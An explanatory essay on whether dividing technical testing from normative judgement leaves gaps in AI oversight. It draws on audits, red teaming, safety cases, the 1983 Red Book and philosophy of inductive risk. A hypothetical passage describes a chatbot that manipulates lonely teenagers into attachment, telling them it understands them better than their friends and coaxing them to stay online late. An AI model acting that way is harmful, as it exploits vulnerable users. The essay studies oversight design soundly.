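# Whether splitting technical from normative review leaves gaps in AI oversight

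## What are technical and normative review, and how are they split?

Technical review establishes facts about a system, including whether it meets a stated requirement. A technical reviewer might measure how often a chatbot gives wrong medical answers, or check that it refuses certain requests. Normative review judges whether a risk, a use or a requirement is acceptable. Organisations that build or regulate artificial intelligence (AI) often assign the two kinds of review to different people. Engineers and auditors measure the system, while a board, an executive or a legislature decides what is good enough. Some problems may then be nobody's responsibility, which is the main concern about this split.

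A hypothetical company wants to release a chatbot for users aged 13 to 17. Its staff write a content policy that bans instructions for self-harm, encouragement of extreme dieting, sexual material and help with buying drugs. In March, a board of outside advisers debates the policy and approves it. In September, after the chatbot is finished, testers send it 2,000 prompts and count the replies that break the policy. The test plan allows up to ten such replies, or 0.5%. The testers find six, and the company releases the chatbot.

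The board did normative review here and the testers did technical review. Each had a remit, meaning the questions that a reviewer has authority to answer. The testers' remit contained one compliance question, meaning a question about whether something meets a rule that the reviewer did not set and may not challenge. A tester who thought the policy too lax had no way to report that opinion. The board could have challenged the policy, but its remit did not cover the chatbot, which did not yet exist when the board met. The 0.5% figure is an acceptance threshold, the level of risk or performance at which a system counts as good enough. Because a worse result would have stopped the release, the test was also a release criterion, meaning a test result or approval that can block a launch.

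*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) describes how thresholds like 0.5% are set and used. Risk assessors ask what could go wrong, how severe it would be and what is unacceptable. Someone turns their answers into test requirements with thresholds. Testers run the tests, and managers use the passes, fails and failure rates to decide whether to deploy the system or block it. In the example, the board judged what was unacceptable and the testers ran the tests, so whoever drafted the test plan had to turn "unacceptable" into "0.5%".

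That step depends on values as well as calculation. The entry *tolerable risk* (2013) in Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, defines the term as risk that people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society". *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) goes further, arguing that every step of a risk calculation begins with normative judgements. This is close to the philosophical idea of inductive risk, which is the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis, where the seriousness of the error depends on values.

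There are still good reasons to divide the work. Measuring a model's behaviour and weighing harms to children call for different training. Findings on narrow questions are also easier to enforce. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a survey for the US non-profit Center for Democracy & Technology, places assessments on a spectrum from exploratory ones, which look for any harm, to specific ones, which check a single metric or requirement. Specific assessments are well suited to triggering consequences, such as compulsory fixes or a bar on market access, while exploratory ones leave an organisation more room to avoid awkward topics. But Bogen also warns that settling on specific metrics too early can obscure important concerns.

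### Four forms of oversight

An ethics board is a group appointed to advise or rule on whether an organisation's products or uses are acceptable. It usually considers whether the organisation should do something, and on what conditions. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) gives "What level of risk is acceptable?" and "How fair is fair enough?" as examples of the normative thresholds that make risk assessment hard. A board's remit can also include technical work, such as commissioning tests or trying to bypass a safety filter. Management or the directors normally make the decision afterwards. An external board can bind a company by contract, but the worst legal consequence of ignoring it is liability for breach. When the paper was written, the only ethics board with binding powers was Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on content moderation.

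An audit is an examination of a system or organisation against stated criteria, usually by someone outside the team that built it. The auditor typically asks whether the system or organisation meets those criteria, and *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) calls an external check of this sort a "criterion audit". *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) sorts audits into ethical, legal and technical ones according to the baseline they use. Even an ethical auditor is answering a compliance question when they take a set of principles as given and check a system against them. The choice of criteria therefore matters a great deal. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want auditors to be able to define metrics and criteria themselves instead of only validating what a company has preselected. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) warns that audits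 can satisfy a standard on paper and still fail to produce what the standard's creators wanted. Under Brundage and colleagues' proposal, the full findings go to directors, executives and in some cases regulators, who decide what to do about them.

A red team consists of people asked to find harmful or unwanted behaviour in a system before or after release. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) asks broadly what the developers did, or failed to do, that could lead to failure in real conditions, but in practice a team's brief may be much narrower. Bogen distinguishes red teaming that looks for unforeseen harms, which needs a wide range of testers who are free to explore, from red teaming that checks a particular safeguard, which may suit specialists with fixed definitions and protocols. Checking a safeguard is close to checking compliance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes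 that a team's membership and instructions can significantly influence what it finds, and that finding nothing does not mean the risk is low. The organisation decides which findings to act on.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for "a given application in a given operating environment", in the words of a safety engineering definition quoted in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides the document into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. For the chatbot for teenagers, the objective might be a maximum rate of serious harm among users. The argument would be that the filters keep harm below that rate, the evidence would include the 2,000 test prompts, and the scope might cover English conversations in the company's own app. A reviewer can check whether the evidence supports the argument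 without asking whether the objective is right. Developers use the safety case to decide on deployment, and regulators can use it to judge compliance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that there is no established mechanism for validating a developer's decision to accept a risk before release.

Executives often make the final choice, whatever the form of review. Under Microsoft's framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), executive officers or their delegates receive the capability assessments with a recommendation on deployment. Whoever writes the recommendation must argue both that mitigation has reduced the risk to low or medium and that the model's marginal benefits outweigh the remaining risk. The same executive can therefore end up judging both the technical and normative questions from a summary someone else wrote.

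### Four kinds of failure

Suppose the chatbot, over weeks of conversation, tells lonely users that it understands them better than their friends do and coaxes them to stay online past midnight. No single reply breaks the content policy. The testers checked the replies against the policy, the board had approved the policy, and neither group had the job of asking whether a product that encourages this kind of attachment is acceptable for a 14-year-old. This kind of failure is an unasked question, a problem that no reviewer was responsible for examining.

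Now suppose one tester did notice the problem. During a long trial conversation, the chatbot called itself her only real friend, and she described the exchange in a comments field. The board might never see her comment because the report template has room only for totals. Or the launch manager might see it and set it aside because it matches no clause in the policy. Either case is a lost finding, meaning that a reviewer noticed a problem but the people who decide never heard about it or gave it no weight.

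A different problem arises if all six bad replies concerned eating disorders and only 40 of the 2,000 prompts touched on that subject. The failure rate is then 0.3% overall but 15% for the teenagers who most need the chatbot to behave well. By averaging across all the prompts, whoever wrote the test plan decided how much risk a vulnerable minority should bear, probably without thinking of it as an ethical choice, and the board never learned that anyone had made one. This is a hidden value judgement, meaning a technical choice, such as a threshold or metric, that settles a value question unnoticed.

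Finally, in a case of overruled advice, both reviews work but the decision-maker goes ahead despite the warning. Suppose the testers broke the results down by topic, the board called 15% intolerable, and both told the chief executive so in a meeting. She understood them, but a competitor was about to launch, so she released the chatbot anyway.

### When the split is to blame

Finding a gap between two reviewers does not prove that the gap caused the harm. A failure can be attributed to the split if a single reviewer responsible for both technical and normative review would probably have caught the problem with the same evidence and time, and with the two reviewers' combined authority. These conditions must stay the same because almost any review would do better with another six months or a veto.

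The lost finding is the easiest gap to attribute to the split between technical and normative review. The tester had the transcript in front of her, and if she had also been responsible for judging whether the chatbot was fit for teenagers, she would not have needed to pass the finding on through a form. But if she left it out of her report because she was exhausted, or because a manager told her to, combining the two roles would have changed little.

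It is harder to tell whether the split caused the unasked question. If all 2,000 prompts were single messages, the transcripts contained no sign of attachment for any reviewer to find, even one with both remits. The split is to blame only if a wider remit would probably have led that reviewer to spend some of the same hours on long conversations. Whether the split is to blame for the hidden value judgement depends on a similar guess. A reviewer who had thought about which children were at risk might well have broken the results down by topic, but one who averages out of habit would still have averaged them under a wider remit.

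Overruled advice fails the test because a single reviewer would have taken the same warning to the same chief executive, with no more power to stop her. The reviewers lacked authority, and the remedies for that, such as a veto or a regulator, have little to do with how the questions are divided. But overruled advice needs to be distinguished carefully from a lost finding. If she dismissed the warning because testers "don't do ethics" and ethicists "don't understand the numbers", then she never gave the finding any weight, and the division of labour played some part.

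The test applies to only one failure at a time. A joint reviewer who would have caught that failure might have missed another that a specialist would have found.

Its answers also depend heavily on inquiries, whose writers know how things turned out. The chatbot company left hundreds of questions unasked before the launch, and most of these omissions were harmless, but one looks glaring after a child comes to harm. The official inquiry into the 1988 Clapham Junction rail crash in London cautioned that almost any decision can look flawed in "the misleading light of hindsight" (text reproduced in *Clapham Rail Crash*, 2022, from JESIP, a British emergency-services programme).

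Experiments give the caution some support. In *Investigators are human too*, Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025) showed 212 people three fictitious hospital incidents, each with the findings of an investigation. The events and findings stayed the same while the patient's outcome varied between little or no harm, severe harm and death. On a five-point scale, the average rating of staff responsibility rose modestly, from 2.99 for little or no harm to 3.25 for death. Participants with expertise in patient safety also showed the bias, but less strongly. Participants rated the incidents as highly avoidable, at about 4 out of 5, whatever happened to the patient, which is a bigger problem for the counterfactual test. If people reach that view so easily, their judgment that a joint reviewer would have caught a problem is weak evidence that one would have.

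Hindsight bias proper is the tendency to see an event as more predictable after learning that it happened. *Complexity in simulation-based education* cites a count of more than 800 articles on the effect and describes it as robust across many settings, including accident investigation. It does not always take the same form. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants rated outcomes as less foreseeable and less inevitable after learning them than before, but their memories of what they had expected shifted towards what had occurred.

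The drift in memory is the more troubling result for an inquiry that relies on witnesses. Hollnagel and Macleod, in *The imperfections of accident analysis*, regard finding a cause as a psychological and social process that can never be completely free of bias. Documents written before the outcome offer some protection against this. The tester's comment from September would be good evidence of a lost finding, and much better evidence than a board member's recollection, a year after the harm, that everyone had felt uneasy about the chatbot.

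## Can a technical finding be kept free of value judgements?

Averaging over all 2,000 prompts was an ordinary technical choice in the chatbot company's test plan, but it involved a hidden value judgement. If technical review is full of such choices, a separate team of testers cannot supply the value-free facts that supporters of the split want other people to weigh. Philosophers of science have argued about this problem since the 1950s, and US regulators later faced it when they tried to control cancer-causing chemicals.

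Supporters of the split mainly want to protect findings from pressure. A tester whose manager loses a bonus if the launch slips has a reason to find six bad replies instead of sixteen. She has less reason to do so if she works for someone else and has no say over the launch. The split also makes it clearer who must answer for the decision. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) describes how Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who pioneered probabilistic risk analysis, held that in a democracy the technologist's role ends with quantifying the risk. He regarded technical experts in decision-making positions as a mark of an autocratic society. Khlaaf and West complain that AI developers now choose their own thresholds.

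Training is another reason to separate technical findings from value judgements, since few legislators can interpret a slide of rat liver. British medical researchers have had a related argument about whether ethics committees should judge a study's science. Results are also easier to compare if the people who produce them leave out their own views of the stakes. If one laboratory overstates a chemical's risk because it fears the chemical, and another understates it because it fears for the industry, a reader cannot tell whether their reports disagree about the chemical or about politics.

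### The Red Book

During the 1970s the US Congress passed many new health and environmental laws, as laboratories were learning to detect suspect chemicals at ever lower concentrations. But scientists had definitely linked fewer than 30 agents to cancer in people, and had tested only about 7,000 of more than five million known substances. Agencies still had to decide what to do about saccharin, asbestos, nitrites in food and formaldehyde insulation, and some critics feared that policy was distorting the science. Congress asked for a study of whether someone other than the agencies should assess the risks. *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), which specialists call the Red Book, was the National Research Council's response.

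Two reforms had been proposed. A House bill, H.R. 638, would have created a council of 15 full-time scientists whose rulings on disputed risks would bind the agencies. The American Industrial Health Council, an industry group, wanted a part-time panel whose findings agencies would presume valid but could reject. Congress had already tried something similar on a smaller scale in 1970, when it put the scientists who would advise the Occupational Safety and Health Administration in a different government department because it thought they would be less exposed to political influence there.

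The Red Book committee distinguished between risk assessment, which uses available facts to define the health effects of a hazard, and risk management, which weighs possible policies and chooses one. These correspond closely to technical and normative review. The committee wanted agencies to keep "a clear conceptual distinction" between the two, but it opposed moving risk assessment into a separate organisation. Regulators need to ask assessors what an estimate means and how it would change under a different rule. The committee found that these exchanges suffered and delays grew when the two groups worked for different organisations.

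Opponents of separation also argued that it would weaken accountability, the reverse of what its supporters claimed. An agency that decides what exposure to permit is making a political judgement, they said, and it can answer for that judgement only if it is responsible for all the reasoning behind it, including the risk estimate. Otherwise, officials could avoid responsibility by pointing to an outside panel's number.

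The committee compared several agencies and found that no single structure produced better assessments than the others. The comparison therefore gives little reason to favour separation. But it could easily have missed a real effect of structure in either direction, because data were sparse, the agencies differed in many other ways, and the members acknowledged relying especially on their own knowledge and experience.

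The committee's other argument came from breaking risk assessment into steps and listing the points at which an assessor has to choose between scientifically plausible options. It found 25 such points in deciding whether a chemical causes harm at all, and 13 more in working out how the harm varies with the dose. For example, an assessor has to decide whether to count benign tumours as evidence of cancer, when some probably turn malignant and others probably do not, and whether one positive animal study is enough or two are needed. When the evidence narrows the options without settling the choice, the assessor has to decide how cautious to be, which is partly a question of policy.

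These choices can change the answer greatly. An earlier study by the same council had estimated the dose of dimethylnitrosamine, a carcinogen, that would give cancer to one rat in a million. Laboratories cannot observe an effect that rare, so scientists use mathematical models to extrapolate from high doses. Two of the models in use gave doses of 0.03 and 0.04 parts per billion, while another gave 2.7. A regulator who wanted to keep the rats' risk at one in a million would therefore set a limit 90 times stricter under the most cautious model than under the most lenient. The method of converting doses from animals to people could change the estimated risk by a further factor of up to 35.

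The National Research Council committee called these decisions "risk assessment policy". It argued that moving the assessors to a separate organisation would move the policy decisions there too, and that organisation would then need to become politically accountable. The committee preferred guidelines that state in advance which assumptions assessors should use, written assessments that explain each choice, and review by independent scientists before an agency announces its plans. Guidelines set in advance make it much harder for an assessor to pick cautious assumptions for a chemical the agency wants to restrict and lenient ones for a chemical it wants to leave alone. Someone still has to make a value judgement about how cautious the guidelines should be, but outsiders can see that judgement and object to it.

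### How later committees revised it

Ten years later D. Warner North, who had served on the Red Book committee, suggested that agencies had arguably taken the separation too far. In remarks published in the National Research Council's *Issues in Risk Assessment* (1993), he stressed that the committee had asked for a distinction between two activities and had wanted the people doing them to keep talking. He also said that assessors following the guidelines had begun to use simple procedures, suitable for a first screening of many chemicals, in decisions with large economic and health consequences. The guidelines allowed them to replace a standard assumption with better science, but they rarely did so, and the value judgement that the guidelines were meant to expose became routine.

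The National Research Council's *Understanding Risk* (1996) moved further from the idea that experts first establish the risk and others then respond to it. It examines risk characterisation, the step at which assessors summarise their findings for decision-makers. It treats this step as full of value-laden judgements and calls for dialogue between technical experts and the citizens a decision affects. It describes a process in which analysis and deliberation alternate, so that discussion guides what the analysts study and their results inform the next discussion. The committee also quoted advice from an earlier review of US nuclear weapons sites that the public should take part from the start, when officials plan an assessment and define its scope.

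For the chatbot, this would mean asking teenagers and parents what worried them before writing the test plan. One of them might well have mentioned late-night conversations, and the testers could then have measured attachment with their ordinary methods. The proposal is plausible, but there was little evidence for it in 1996. The committee acknowledged that *Understanding Risk* relied on many examples nobody had carefully evaluated, and that the field had no clear definition of success for such a process.

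In *Science and Decisions* (2009), another committee of the same council kept the Red Book's distinction but added a planning stage before the assessment, where decision-makers, assessors and affected groups would settle which options the assessment needed to compare. The committee still insisted that officials' preferences among those options should not influence the results.

### The argument from inductive risk

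The Red Book committee drew its conclusion from cases. The philosopher Richard Rudner had reached a similar one thirty years earlier by asking what it means for a scientist to accept a hypothesis.

He was arguing against the value-free ideal, the view that values may influence which questions scientists study but only evidence and reasoning should determine their conclusions. Douglas's *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* traces part of the ideal's appeal to the cultural conflicts of the 1930s and 1940s. Philosophers who wanted to keep science above those conflicts distinguished the context of discovery, in which a scientist comes upon an idea, from the context of justification, in which scientists assess the evidence for it. They allowed culture and temperament a role in discovery but not in justification.

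In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) argues that scientific reasoning itself requires ethical judgements. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is an ethical question. We should want much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner thought that earlier critics of the value-free ideal had made things too easy for its defenders by pointing out only that scientists choose their problems and bring their biases to work. Defenders could accept both points and reply that choosing a problem happens before the science starts and that good scientists try to keep their biases out.

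Rudner found the same choice in statistics. A researcher who tests a hypothesis must choose a significance level, which limits how often the test produces a certain kind of error. The textbook he quotes gives 1%, 5% and 0.3% as the usual levels and says there is "nothing sacred" about them.

This choice can decide whether the chatbot passes. Six bad replies put it under its limit of 0.5%, but the testers might have been lucky with their prompts. If the prompts were a random sample of real use, the testers could use standard statistics to say with 80% confidence that the true rate is below about 0.45%, and the chatbot would pass. If the company demanded 95% confidence, they could say only that the rate is below about 0.59%, and the chatbot would fail. The same transcripts can therefore lead to either result, depending on how much the company minds releasing a chatbot that breaks the limit,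 compared with delaying one that meets it.

Rudner's argument applies to the compliance question, "Does the system meet the standard?", because it needs a yes or no answer. Answering it therefore involves a value judgement, but the testers don't have to make that judgement themselves. A board could write "with 95% confidence" into the standard, and the testers would then apply a level of caution that the board had chosen openly. In the example, the test plan only compared the number of bad replies with ten, and nobody seems to have thought about confidence.

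Rudner said his argument was about the logic of accepting hypotheses, not how working scientists behave. He did not think it permitted bias. He argued that scientists who make value judgements without noticing leave part of their method uncontrolled, and that objectivity requires them to be precise about which judgements they are making.

### Reporting probabilities instead

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgement, and concluded that scientists should stop accepting hypotheses. He suggested that their proper job is to say how probable a hypothesis is on the available evidence and to let others act on that probability.

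His main example is a batch of polio vaccine. Tests on a sample give a definite probability that the batch contains no active virus. A doctor may want to give the vaccine to children, and a vet may want to give it to pet monkeys. The same probability could be high enough for the monkeys but too low for the children, so a scientist who declares the batch safe or unsafe fails one of them. Adopting the strictest standard anyone might need does not help, because it is wrong for every less demanding use. If the scientist reports only the probability, the doctor and the vet can each reach the right decision.

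This is a direct defence of dividing the work. It also fits an episode described by the Red Book committee, in which a panel of government scientists produced a single assessment of formaldehyde for several agencies, which did not all regulate it in the same way. The committee did not regard this as a failure. Agencies with different laws and responsibilities can reasonably respond differently to the same facts.

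Jeffrey's rule for combining probabilities with values is simple enough to apply to a release decision. Let *p* be the probability that a model is harmful, in some sense that the company has defined. Let *R* be the loss from wrongful release, meaning release of a model that turns out to be harmful, and let *W* be the loss from wrongful withholding, meaning a harmless model that users never receive. Releasing the model carries an expected loss of *p* × *R*. Withholding it carries an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × *W*. The company should choose the smaller expected loss, so it should withhold the model if

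*p* × *R* > (1 − *p*) × *W*.

Rearranging this gives a threshold for the probability. The company should withhold the model whenever *p* is greater than *W* / (*R* + *W*).

Suppose the testers estimate *p* at 5%, and two companies are considering the same model. One wants to use it to give teenagers health advice, and its board judges that wrongly releasing the model would be 50 times as bad as wrongly withholding it. The other wants to use it to draft advertisements that an editor will check, and its board judges that wrongly releasing it would be 4 times as bad.

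| | Health advice | Advertisements |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from wrongful release (*R*) | 50 | 4 |
| Loss from wrongful withholding (*W*) | 1 | 1 |
| Threshold for *p* | 1/51, about 2% | 1/5, or 20% |
| Expected loss from release at *p* = 5% | 2.5 | 0.2 |
| Expected loss from withholding at *p* = 5% | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Decision | Withhold | Release |

Given the same 5%, one company blocks the release and the other permits it, though neither has misread the evidence. The testers could calculate what happens at any given ratio without knowing about teenagers or advertisements. They can report *p* and leave each board to supply *R* and *W*. Only the ratio between the two losses matters, so the boards do not have to put a monetary value on harm to a child.

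Jeffrey's proposal requires someone to know *p*. For cases in which nobody can assign such probabilities, the statistician Abraham Wald had proposed choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Under the simplest form of this rule, which ignores the test results, both companies would withhold the model, since a loss of 1 is smaller than a loss of 4 or 50. Jeffrey thought the rule far too pessimistic as a general policy but allowed that it might suit some decisions, though he had no account of which ones. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* argues that some AI technologies present deep uncertainties, in which nobody can calculate how likely or how serious the bad outcomes are. A technical reviewer who reports "we cannot estimate *p*" has given the board useful information, but the board then has to choose a rule as well as a ratio.

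### What is already inside the 5%

Rudner had anticipated the suggestion that scientists should report only probabilities. He argued that a scientist who determines that a probability is 5% accepts the hypothesis that it is 5%, and that accepting any hypothesis requires a value judgement. Jeffrey replied that it is not a scientist's job to accept any hypotheses, including those about probabilities. But he counted Rudner's objection among the most serious difficulties for his view, and conceded that those difficulties might be fatal to it.

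Jeffrey's reply seems right as a point of logic. Someone can be 5% confident that it will rain without first accepting a theory about her own confidence. But the objection gains force when a technical reviewer has to write something down. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, revives Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, arguing that they have to make value judgements for deep-seated practical reasons. She generalises Rudner's assumption about the form in which they must communicate their results. Suppose a tester thinks the probability of harm is somewhere between 3% and 12%, and the release form offers only "low" for anything under 5% and "medium" for anything above it. It is hard to see how the tester could choose a box without considering the consequences of choosing the wrong one.

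Gregor Betz's *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (2013) argues that scientists can avoid value judgements by hedging their findings until they reach a claim that is beyond reasonable doubt. They do not have to give a precise probability, or any probability. They can instead give a range, state their assumptions or say only that an outcome is possible. When nobody seriously doubts a claim, scientists do not need to weigh the consequences of its being wrong. The tester could cross out the boxes and write "between 3% and 12%, on the assumption that users behave like the people in our trial".

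Betz's proposal is much more practical than Jeffrey's, and the chatbot testers could have followed it. They could have written that six of 2,000 single-message prompts produced replies that broke the policy, that all six concerned eating disorders, and that nobody had tested longer conversations. These statements would have been safe to assert whatever anyone thought about the stakes, and a board would have learned far more from them than from "0.3%, pass".

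But hedging works only for choices that the testers notice. Testers make many choices before they estimate any probability, and a careful report of the result can leave those choices out. The most basic is what to test. A team that tests only single messages to save money can report an accurate estimate that leaves out attachment.

Deciding when to stop testing also involves a value judgement. Suppose the limit on the chatbot's failure rate is 0.5% and its true rate is 1%. A test of 2,000 prompts that allows ten failures will pass it by luck only about one time in 100. A test of 200 prompts that allows one failure applies the same limit, but it will pass the same chatbot about 40 times in 100. Whoever chooses the smaller test decides that better knowledge is not worth running another 1,800 prompts, and users will bear most of the harm if that decision is wrong. Jeffrey could fairly answer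 that an honest probability would reflect the smaller sample, so nobody who read it would be misled, but the choice of sample size would still depend on that value judgement.

Testers also have to classify what they see. Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) discusses a 1978 study in which researchers fed dioxin to rats. Other pathologists later re-examined the slides of the rats' livers and disagreed about how many showed tumours. Counting borderline slides as cancerous tends to overstate the danger, which may burden industry needlessly, while counting them as harmless tends to understate it, which may expose people to a poison. Statistical analysis cannot settle the matter afterwards, because it depends on how the slides were classified. The chatbot's testers face the same problem if a user asks how to eat less and the chatbot lists the lowest-calorie foods in the supermarket.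 If the testers count five such replies as encouragement of extreme dieting, the number of failures rises from six to eleven and the launch stops.

Even the choice of a unit of measurement can involve a value judgement. Khlaaf and West describe Starr's example of one person who is disabled for a year and 365 people who are each disabled for a day. Both cases total 365 days of disability, but under what Starr called an individual value system, the first is worse because each further day harms the same person more than the last. A technical reviewer who reports only the total has taken a side on whether the cases are equally bad, and readers cannot tell from the total which case it describes.

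There are far too many reasonable sets of choices to report the result under each one, though that would help, so somebody has to decide which few to show. If each of the Red Book's 38 decision points offered only two options, and they all arose in one assessment, there would be about 275 billion combinations.

Most of a tester's choices of method would not affect a particular decision. Suppose that one defensible way of extrapolating from the test to a year of real use puts the probability of harm at 1%, and another puts it at 5%. An advertising company that accepts any probability below 20% can release the model without settling which method is better. For a health company with a threshold of about 2%, the choice of method determines whether it releases the model to teenagers. A tester who doesn't know how the companies' boards view the losses cannot tell which of her choices to explain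 in the body of the report and which to put in a footnote.

### Value judgements in machine learning

These arguments also apply to machine learning, where developers make choices about error when they build a system as well as when they test it. In *Values and Inductive Risk in Machine Learning Modelling* (2021), the philosopher Koray Karaca examined models that sort cases into two classes, such as diseased and healthy. These models can raise false alarms or miss real cases, and reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. Karaca argued that developers have to weigh the two kinds against each other while they construct and tune the model, so they may make this value judgement long before anyone uses the output. In *On Predicting Recidivism* (2022), Justin Biddle made a broader case about software that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. He found value-laden trade-offs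 throughout its design, including the choice of data, the definition of reoffending and the measure of fairness.

The choice of a performance score is a simple example of a technical decision that involves a value judgement. Suppose hospitals test two models on the same 1,000 scans, ten of which show cancer. The cautious model misses one cancer and raises 29 false alarms, so it is right 97% of the time. The sparing model misses five cancers and raises five false alarms, so it is right 99% of the time. A ranking by accuracy puts the sparing model first, because accuracy treats a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad. If a missed cancer is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the total loss is 79 for the cautious model and 255 for the sparing one. If it is only four times as bad, the totals are 33 and 25, and the sparing model is better.

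Much of this value judgement is easy to remove. The testers can report missed cancers and false alarms separately, and a hospital can apply its own weights to them. Jeffrey's division of labour works well here, and the 99% figure was a poor one to report only because it left out information the testers already had.

Value judgements made earlier in the process are harder to remove. Suppose the chatbot's testers grade the 2,000 replies with another AI model, whose developers tuned it to avoid flagging acceptable replies. If it misses half of the bad replies, it will flag six when there are twelve, and twelve would have stopped the launch. The count of six depends partly on another company's decision about which errors a grader should avoid, though it looks like an observation and the testers may never have heard of that decision. They could check the grader against human judgements on a sample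 of replies, but the people labelling the sample would still have to decide whether a list of low-calorie foods breaks the policy.

### What follows for separate review

The value-free ideal is untenable in light of these arguments, at least in its strict form. Jeffrey and Betz show that technical reviewers can leave many decisions to others, and rightly recommend it. But they do not show that reviewers can choose a test, decide when to stop testing and classify borderline cases without any view about which mistakes matter.

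Most reasons for splitting technical from normative review do not require technical findings to be entirely free of value judgements. One such reason is to protect testers from pressure. In *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), Douglas distinguished two roles that values can play in scientific reasoning. They play an indirect role when they help to decide how much evidence is enough, and a direct role when they serve as reasons for a conclusion. She accepted the indirect role throughout science but thought that the direct role had no place in judging what the evidence shows. A tester can therefore properly demand more evidence because the users are children, but not leave out four bad replies because her manager wants to launch. An independent team can guard against the direct role while acknowledging that values still affect how much evidence it requires.

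Simply merging the two reviews would not help either. A joint reviewer would still have to choose a model for extrapolation, a sample size and a way of counting borderline replies. She might choose better, since she would have the children in mind, but she might also leave less of a record. When testers report to a separate board, someone has to write the finding down, which lets the board ask how the testers arrived at it. A person who does both jobs can decide without writing the finding down. Rudner's argument gives no reason to expect that she would notice a hidden value judgement that separate reviewers had missed.

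The arguments are strong objections to one version of the split, in which testers learn nothing about the stakes and pass a single number to a board that knows nothing about the test. The testers then can't tell which of their choices could change the decision, and the board doesn't know they made any. A fairly modest remedy is for the board to explain before testing starts which harms it fears most and roughly how it weighs them, and for the testers to report the choices that would change the outcome. The chatbot's testers could have shown the board both the 0.3% and the 15% without giving it any control over how they counted.

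## What happened when research review was divided into science and ethics?

Britain's national rules for medical research included a version of this split. Researchers who want to study National Health Service patients usually need a favourable opinion from a research ethics committee, a panel of volunteers that includes doctors, scientists and people with no research background. The Health Research Authority's *Peer / Scientific review of research* (2012) quotes the 2001 rules, under which it was "not the task" of a committee to carry out additional scientific review. Experts in the relevant methods were supposed to have critiqued the study already, and the committee only had to satisfy itself that their review was adequate. In 2005 a government advisory group also recommended that committees deal with ethics and leave the science to others.

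Scientific review covered a study's methods, its relation to earlier research and whether it was needed. Ethical review covered the balance of risks and benefits and what the researchers would tell participants. This division only roughly matches the one between technical and normative review, because whether a study is worth doing is partly a question of value.

### Is the distinction incoherent?

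Dawson and Yentis (2007), in *Contesting the science/ethics distinction in the review of clinical research*, argue that nobody can judge a study's ethics without judging its methods. Their example is a trial that found a mechanical treatment for head lice more effective than medicated shampoos. An editorial in the journal that published the trial criticised how the researchers had assigned people to treatments and pointed out that they had given only one dose of shampoo, contrary to the usual recommendations.

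Dawson and Yentis spell out what would follow if these criticisms were right, without saying whether they were. The participants would have risked side effects and gone without standard care for an unreliable result. Later patients might get the worse treatment because doctors believed that result. The study would also have spent money that a better one needed, and people who heard about it might be less willing to volunteer for research. A flaw in the method would therefore be an ethical objection to running the trial.

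They then imagine that the trial reaches an ethics committee with a favourable scientific review, and a committee member notices the single dose. Under the policy of the time, the committee could not refuse the study on that ground, because doing so would amount to conducting its own scientific review. This would be a lost finding, since a member noticed the problem but the rules gave the observation no weight. Dawson and Yentis conclude that a committee must reject a study with a poor scientific basis, because the committee's job is to weigh harms against benefits.

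One defence of the policy is that committee members are amateurs. Dawson and Yentis, who both sat on such committees, reply that in their experience members often find flaws that experts in the field have missed. Researchers often choose their own scientific reviewers, who may approve a colleague's work as a favour or share the researchers' blind spots. Another defence is that a committee could make sure participants know about a study's weaknesses and let them decide whether to take part. Dawson and Yentis think this would abandon the committee's responsibility to protect participants.

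The argument is convincing about what committees should be free to ask, but it does not show that the distinction between science and ethics is incoherent. Judging whether a trial is ethical requires knowing whether it can answer its research question, just as judging whether a bridge is safe enough requires knowing what load it can bear. But one person can supply the fact and another the judgement. Dawson and Yentis themselves want experts to carry out scientific reviews and oppose committees doing so ad hoc. Their example does rule out a committee that must accept the expert's answer without being able to question it.

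### The complaint of "ethics creep"

Many researchers thought the committees were already doing too much. The sociologist Kevin Haggerty had coined the term "ethics creep" for ethical regulation that spreads to new kinds of research while tightening its control over the kinds it already covers. On this view, a committee that criticises a sample size has exceeded its remit, and calling the problem ethical is a way of claiming authority over it.

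Repeated review also has drawbacks. For *Science review in research ethics committees*, Humphreys, Thomas and Martin interviewed 20 members of the independent British committees that review Phase I trials, which are early tests of new drugs in people. The members thought they should examine and approve the science even when a more competent body with legal responsibility for it had already done so. Humphreys and colleagues compare this to double jeopardy. They say it can delay research and make it more expensive without any compensating benefit, although they allow that society may require it as a condition of experiments on people.

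At a meeting in 2011, the philosopher Julian Savulescu argued that no ethics committee could have the expertise to review the science of every proposal it received. A committee might consider a gene therapy, a questionnaire about grief and a new hip joint on the same afternoon. If its members overrule specialists on all three, they will sometimes block good studies by mistake.

### What the committees did in practice

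Angell, Bryman and colleagues, in *Never mind the scientific quality, feel the ethics?*, examined 141 letters that committees had sent to researchers, mostly in 2005 and 2006. In each letter the committee either refused the application or gave a provisional opinion, meaning the researchers had to answer its questions before it decided. The committees raised scientific issues in 104 letters (74%). They asked about sampling, including whom the study would recruit and how many people it needed, in 68 letters, and about the choice of methods in 52.

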